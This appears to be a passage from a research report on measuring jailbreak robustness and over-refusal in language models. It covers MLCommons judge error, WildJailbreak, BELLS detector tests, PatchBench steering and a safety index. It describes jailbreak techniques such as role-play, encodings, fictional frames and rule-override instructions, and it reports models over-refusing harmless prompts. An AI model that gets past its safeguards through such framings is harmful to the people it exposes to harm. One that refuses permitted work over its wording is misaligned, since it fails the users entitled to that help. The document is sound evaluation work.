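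Such mistakes can change which attack appears strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack that repeatedly tries random edits had the highest measured success rate on one small model, but the lowest after correction for responses wrongly flagged as harmful. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

### Judge error and the Resilience Gap

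MLCommons checked its judges against human labels. The version 0.5 judge labeled 17.1% of unsafe responses safe and 29.7% of safe responses unsafe. The version 1.0 judge, which combined several models, had corresponding error rates of 16.4% and 37.9%. For both versions, MLCommons preferred wrongly flagging safe responses to missing unsafe ones. It rejected one candidate for version 0.5 that wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe responses but missed 84.8% of unsafe ones.

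The human labels for version 1.0 also have weaknesses. They cover 859 responses, all from 15 seeds. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of these and agreed closely on whether each was unsafe (reliability score 0.88). They agreed less on how far a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and how much practical help it gave (0.63). One person labelled the remaining 819. Maple and colleagues also used the labelled set to choose between judges, which tends to make the chosen judge's error rates look better than they would on new responses.

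The judge's false-alarm rate can't have been 37.9% across the whole benchmark. Even if every response under attack had been safe, a rate that high would have led it to flag 37.9% of them, about twice the 18.65% it did flag. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the headline results.

It might seem that using the same judge in both conditions would cancel its errors. If the judge catches a share $h$ of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones in both conditions, and the true unsafe rates are $\alpha_0$ for seeds and $\alpha_A$ under attack, the expected gap is

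$$E[\text{RG}] = (h - f)(\alpha_A - \alpha_0)$$

Constant errors make the measured gap smaller than the true one. For example, if $h$ is 84% and $f$ is 10%, a true rise of 20 points appears as a rise of about 15.

The more serious danger is that the judge may wrongly flag more safe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues say that both people and models find responses to attacked prompts harder to judge. Suppose 5% of responses are truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches 84% of them. If it wrongly flags 7% of safe responses to seed prompts but 15% of safe responses to attacked prompts, the measured unsafe rate rises from 10.9% to 18.5%. This is almost exactly the rise MLCommons reported, even though the attack in this example did not increase the share of unsafe responses.

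Judge error alone probably didn't cause the rise, since it would also have to explain why small systems did so much worse than large ones and why role-play worked so much better than misspelling. Still, a paired test can't rule out judge error just by using the same judge for both sets of responses. Testers also need human labels for responses to both the seeds and the attacked prompts, ideally from each system.

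MLCommons also grades systems relative to a reference system, partly to offset errors common to all of them. A system gets the lowest grade, "Poor", if its rate of unsafe responses is at least three times the reference rate. But false alarms bring this ratio closer to 1. Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference and 15% for another system, and the judge, as above, catches 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 13.7% and 21.1%, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5 and the system's grade rises from "Poor" to "Fair".

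Maple and colleagues publish no margins of error. They explain that the judge returns only a yes or no, so any margin would reflect sampling and leave out uncertainty about the judge. For this reason, they withhold each system's results for individual hazards and attack categories. They also say the published unsafe rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates".

### What the pairing isolates

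A paired test rules out some explanations for a rise in unsafe answers and leaves others open.

| Possible source of the difference | Does the paired test control for it? |
|---|---|
| The harm requested | Yes, if the attacked prompt still makes the same request |
| The system and its settings | Yes |
| The scoring rules | Yes |
| The number of tries | Only if the score averages single responses or both conditions get equal tries |
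| The judge's mistakes | No, because their frequency may change under attack |
| The effect of any rewording | No |
| The system's ability to understand the prompt | No |
| Refusals triggered by the prompt's form | No |

The Resilience Gap therefore measures the combined effect, as scored by one judge, of replacing a set of seeds with a particular set of attacked prompts. Developers can use it to check whether known attacks make a system less safe, but it doesn't show how much of the change depends on anything specifically adversarial.

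Adding neutral rewordings would separate the effect of an attack from that of ordinary variation, provided the tester also checked the judge on all three sets of responses. The comparison would still be slightly uneven, because Maple and colleagues chose the attack settings that worked best on other prompts, whereas a tester would normally use neutral rewordings without selecting among them. An attack might therefore produce more unsafe answers than the rewordings because of its mechanism or because someone had selected its most effective version.

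A tester could separate the effect of selection from the effect of the attack's mechanism by selecting ordinary paraphrases in the same way as the attack. The tester would try several styles of paraphrase on a few practice prompts, keep the style that drew the most unsafe answers, and apply it to the real seeds. Suppose unselected paraphrases gave 13% unsafe answers, the selected style 18% and the attack 25%. Selection would account for about 5 of the 12 points between unselected paraphrases and the attack, and the attack's mechanism could account for at most the other 7.

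## Harmless requests as controls for adversarial wording

A model that refuses every prompt resembling a jailbreak will score very well on a jailbreak benchmark. It will also refuse a novelist who wants dialogue for a villain and a programmer who pastes in a line of encoded text. If every adversarially worded prompt in the benchmark contains a harmful request, the tester can't detect this problem, because refusing any of those prompts counts as a success.

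Over-refusal tests are often separate from jailbreak evaluations, according to Scale Labs, which publishes AI benchmarks. They usually use harmless requests in plain wording. XSTest, which is part of HELM Safety, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue page *XSTest*. For example, a model might wrongly refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. But a model could answer all such questions and still refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

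### The four cells

A better control puts harmless requests into the same adversarial wording as the harmful ones. This gives the tester four cells to compare.

| | Plain wording | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The seed prompt | The jailbreak |
| Harmless request | The question about the wine stain | The same question, put to a character who supposedly has no rules |

Let $r$ be the refusal rate in a cell. Two differences are especially useful:

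$$D = r_{\text{harmful, adversarial}} - r_{\text{harmless, adversarial}}$$

$$F = r_{\text{harmless, adversarial}} - r_{\text{harmless, plain}}$$

$D$ measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests when both have adversarial wording. It is zero for a model whose refusals depend only on wording, even if that model refuses every jailbreak. $F$ measures how much more often the model refuses harmless requests when they have adversarial wording.

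The invented refusal rates below show what different patterns would suggest.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, adversarial | Harmless, plain | Harmless, adversarial | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 3% | 3% | It responds to the request, whatever the wording |
| B | 95% | 40% | 3% | 3% | The attacks often get past its safeguards |
| C | 95% | 95% | 3% | 90% | It refuses adversarial wording |
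| D | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% | It is too cautious in general |
| E | 95% | 40% | 3% | 40% | It can't tell harmful from harmless requests in adversarial wording |

Models A and C differ only in the last cell, so a jailbreak test and a plain over-refusal test would give them identical scores. Models B and E would also look the same without that cell. Model B's refusals of jailbreaks show some ability to recognise harm, whereas Model E refuses the harmless prompts in that cell as often as it refuses jailbreaks.

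The last cell would also help show whether the negative Resilience Gaps in the MLCommons results came from systems refusing adversarial wording.

Testers need to count useful answers as well as refusals, and to apply the same techniques to harmless and harmful requests. If the harmless prompts get milder wording, $F$ will be too low.

### WildJailbreak

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, introduced WildJailbreak, which they describe as the first safety-training dataset to cover all four cells. It has 50,050 harmful and 50,050 harmless requests in plain wording, and 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless prompts in adversarial wording.

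To find adversarial wording, Jiang and colleagues searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for those that a moderation tool had flagged. They kept the prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model, and used GPT-4 to identify about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in them. Language models then rewrote each harmful request using two to seven of these tactics. The harmless requests went through a similar process.

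Jiang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different parts of the dataset and general instruction data. Their results include real examples of several patterns in the invented table.

| Safety training | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, adversarial | Harmless requests refused, plain | Harmless requests refused, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
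| Both harmful cells | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain cells | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

The model trained on both harmful cells resisted jailbreaks best, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts in adversarial wording. The plain over-refusal test, XSTest, barely detected this problem. The model's refusal rate there was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four cells.

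The model trained only on jailbreaks refused even fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest (7.2%). But it refused 54.8% of the adversarially worded harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to almost a third of the plain harmful requests. It seems to have learned to recognise jailbreak wording much better than the harm in a request.

The plain requests came from other collections, HarmBench and XSTest, so the table is better for comparing training methods than for measuring the exact effect of wording. The adversarial test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which probably makes the model trained on all four cells look better than it is. On "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which came from a different source, that model still gave harmful answers 14.0% of the time.

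### Over-refusal after training on jailbreaks

Newer models can develop the same problem. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, gave extra safety training to two small models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which already refused many harmful requests. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak jailbreaks and kept the jailbreaks that worked sometimes but not always. They trained each model on half of these, paired with safe responses the model itself had written.

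| Stage | Harmful answers to WildJailbreak jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused, adversarial | Harmless requests refused, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 11.5% and 20.1% | 14–22% | About 5% |
| After training on jailbreaks | 1–3% | 74–94% | 32–55% |
| After training on jailbreaks and harmless adversarial prompts | 3–8% | 30–72% | 14–19% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the models refuse most harmless prompts in adversarial wording. Extra training in general doesn't explain this, because refusals of these prompts rose by at most 10 percentage points when Gupta and colleagues instead trained the models on the same number of plain harmless prompts.

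Gupta and colleagues reversed only part of the damage by adding harmless prompts in adversarial wording, whereas the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on all four cells refused just 1.6% of such prompts. The amount of training may explain much of the difference, since Jiang and colleagues used 50,000 harmless adversarial examples and Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 for each model.

The choice of jailbreaks for training also involved a trade-off. In the mixed training of the 8B model, using the jailbreaks that had worked most often led to harmful answers 5.1% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a random selection. But the model then refused 49% of WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts, compared with 30% for the random selection. A developer who measured only attack success would choose the jailbreaks that had worked most often and miss the increase in refusals. Gupta and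 colleagues therefore argue for judging models on both measures, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

### Testing detectors

The same problem affects detectors that screen prompts before a model answers them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested such detectors with a benchmark called BELLS, which classifies prompts as harmless, borderline or harmful and separately records whether their wording is plain or adversarial. They say that a good detector should also correctly handle a harmless question asked through a jailbreak technique.

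The study used encodings, story templates and an automated attack to turn 990 plain prompts into more than 5,000 adversarial versions. It compared five specialised detectors with six general language models that were simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. The table shows results for the specialised detectors and the best general model.

| Detector | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
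|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The headings of the paper's two detection columns appear to be switched, since the figures labelled "adversarial" match its separate results for plain requests. The table above corrects this. LLM Guard flagged about 80% of jailbreaks but almost no plain harmful questions, so it was evidently responding to the wording. Each of the six general models outscored all five specialised detectors. These results are for 2025 products, and newer detectors may do better.

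The published false-alarm rates are 0.0% for LLM Guard and 0.6% for Prompt Guard, but Mariaccia and colleagues also say both produce many false positives, especially with adversarial wording. The published rates therefore probably cover only plain harmless prompts.

If so, the overall score leaves out the most informative cell. The published scores fit the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{plain}} + d_{\text{adv}}}{2} + 1 - f\right)$$

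where $d_{\text{plain}}$ and $d_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares of harmful prompts flagged in each wording and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every prompt in adversarial wording, and nothing else, would have $d_{\text{plain}} = 0$, $d_{\text{adv}} = 1$ and $f = 0$. It would score 0.75, more than three of the five specialised detectors, without recognising any harm at all.

A model that classifies a prompt as harmful may still answer it. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had separately classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

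### PatchBench and the neighbours of a failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) use harmless controls to test repairs to individual failures. They collected 400 prompts that had drawn practical harmful answers, 50 for each of eight open models. They call these failures jailbreaks, but the two examples in the paper are plain harmful questions, so in practice they define a jailbreak by its effect.

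A language model then writes 29 neighbours for each failure:

- 19 harmful rewordings, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitalisation, spelling or grammar
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure
- 5 harmless prompts with the same alarming words

A good repair makes the model refuse the original harmful prompt and its 19 rewordings but still answer the ten harmless prompts. The correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the preservation score is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse.

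Canesse and colleagues tested four methods of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They used it to make refusals more likely. The table gives their results for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, including changes in its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

| Steering method | Correction | Preservation | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
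| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |

AdaSteer and AST corrected nearly the same share of harmful prompts, but AST made the model refuse about 72% of the harmless ones, compared with 13% for AdaSteer. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered preservation by 26.3 points but the MMLU score by only 0.07, so a test of general ability would not have shown CAST's side effects.

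The two groups of harmless prompts also help explain what triggers the unwanted refusals. With AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the original prompt's structure. With CAST, Gemma's compliance fell more on those that shared the original's alarming words. The two methods therefore need different corrections, but a single over-refusal rate would hide this difference.

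Even without steering, the four models in the main experiment refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts in these groups. Each group began with a prompt that the model had answered, so ordinary rewording must have restored many refusals. It might do the same with the MLCommons seeds.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It averages the two rates but gives more weight to refusals, because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. If it uses an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

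$$S = wR + (1-w)C, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $C$ is the share of harmless requests answered. A model that refused everything would score $w$, which is better than the $1-w$ for a model that answered everything but well short of a perfect score.

The index combines five tests, including an adapted version of FORTRESS, a benchmark of national security and public safety risks. Scale AI, which created FORTRESS, reports its risk and over-refusal scores separately, so readers can tell an overcautious model from a permissive one, a difference that a combined score can hide.

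Four of the index's five tests come from public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index matches harmful and harmless requests by type of harm, but this description of the fifth test mentions only refusals, so it doesn't show whether harmless requests also get adversarial wording.

Results from Jiang and colleagues show how much including the harmless adversarial cell could change an index. Suppose the index gives refusals twice the weight of answers, averages the cells equally within each rate, and counts every harmful request that didn't draw a harmful answer as refused. Without the harmless adversarial cell, the model trained on both harmful cells scores 94.7 and the one trained on all four scores 95.5. With that cell, they score 87.3 and 96.7, so the gap grows from less than one point to more than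 nine.

An index that adds harmless prompts in adversarial wording may need new ones. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped WildGuardTest, which includes such prompts, from a different index because of "high saturation". That index ranks models that make classifications and other decisions, so the change doesn't show that chatbots have stopped over-refusing. The two Llama models that Gupta and colleagues tested refused 20% and 22% of harmless adversarial prompts from the same family of data as WildGuardTest before the models received extra training.

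### Can wording be a reason to refuse?

Some prompts in the harmless adversarial cell are worded to make a model ignore its rules. One WildJailbreak example asks why left-handed people might face prejudice at work, but also tells the model that it is a separate system and needn't follow its existing protocols. A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse such a prompt whatever the question. Hardly anyone needs that instruction to ask about left-handedness, and the sender may be testing a template before adding a harmful request.

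Refusing a harmless question because it comes with an adversarial instruction prevents no harm, since the answer would be just as harmless if the user had asked plainly. The model can ignore the instruction and answer the question. Refusing because of wording makes more sense when the model can't tell what the user wants, for example when it only partly understands an encoded message.

Other adversarial techniques have many legitimate uses, such as writing crime novels, playing characters and decoding text. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant. The next request, framed as a training exercise, is for instructions on how to cause such an accident. The model should answer the first request and refuse the second.

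If a test pairs a harmful request framed as a training exercise with a harmless request that lacks this framing, a model could get both right by refusing anything framed as a training exercise. Real agencies run training exercises, and an analyst might want help writing a quiz about evacuation procedures for one. Adding that request to the test would show whether the model was responding to the harm or the pretext.

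Refusing every prompt that uses a technique blocks more innocent prompts when ordinary users need that technique often. In the earlier invented example, 300 jailbreak attempts and 100 ordinary prompts contained a command to ignore the model's rules. Refusing all 400 would block one innocent prompt for every three jailbreak attempts. If 50,000 prompts asked for fiction and 500 of those were jailbreak attempts, refusing all fiction would block 99 innocent prompts for every jailbreak attempt.

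Testers should therefore report refusals of harmless adversarial prompts separately for each technique. Suppose a test has equal numbers of override commands and fictional frames. A model that refuses 80% of the override commands and none of the fictional frames has an over-refusal rate of 40%. A model that does the reverse has the same rate but would give novelists much more trouble.
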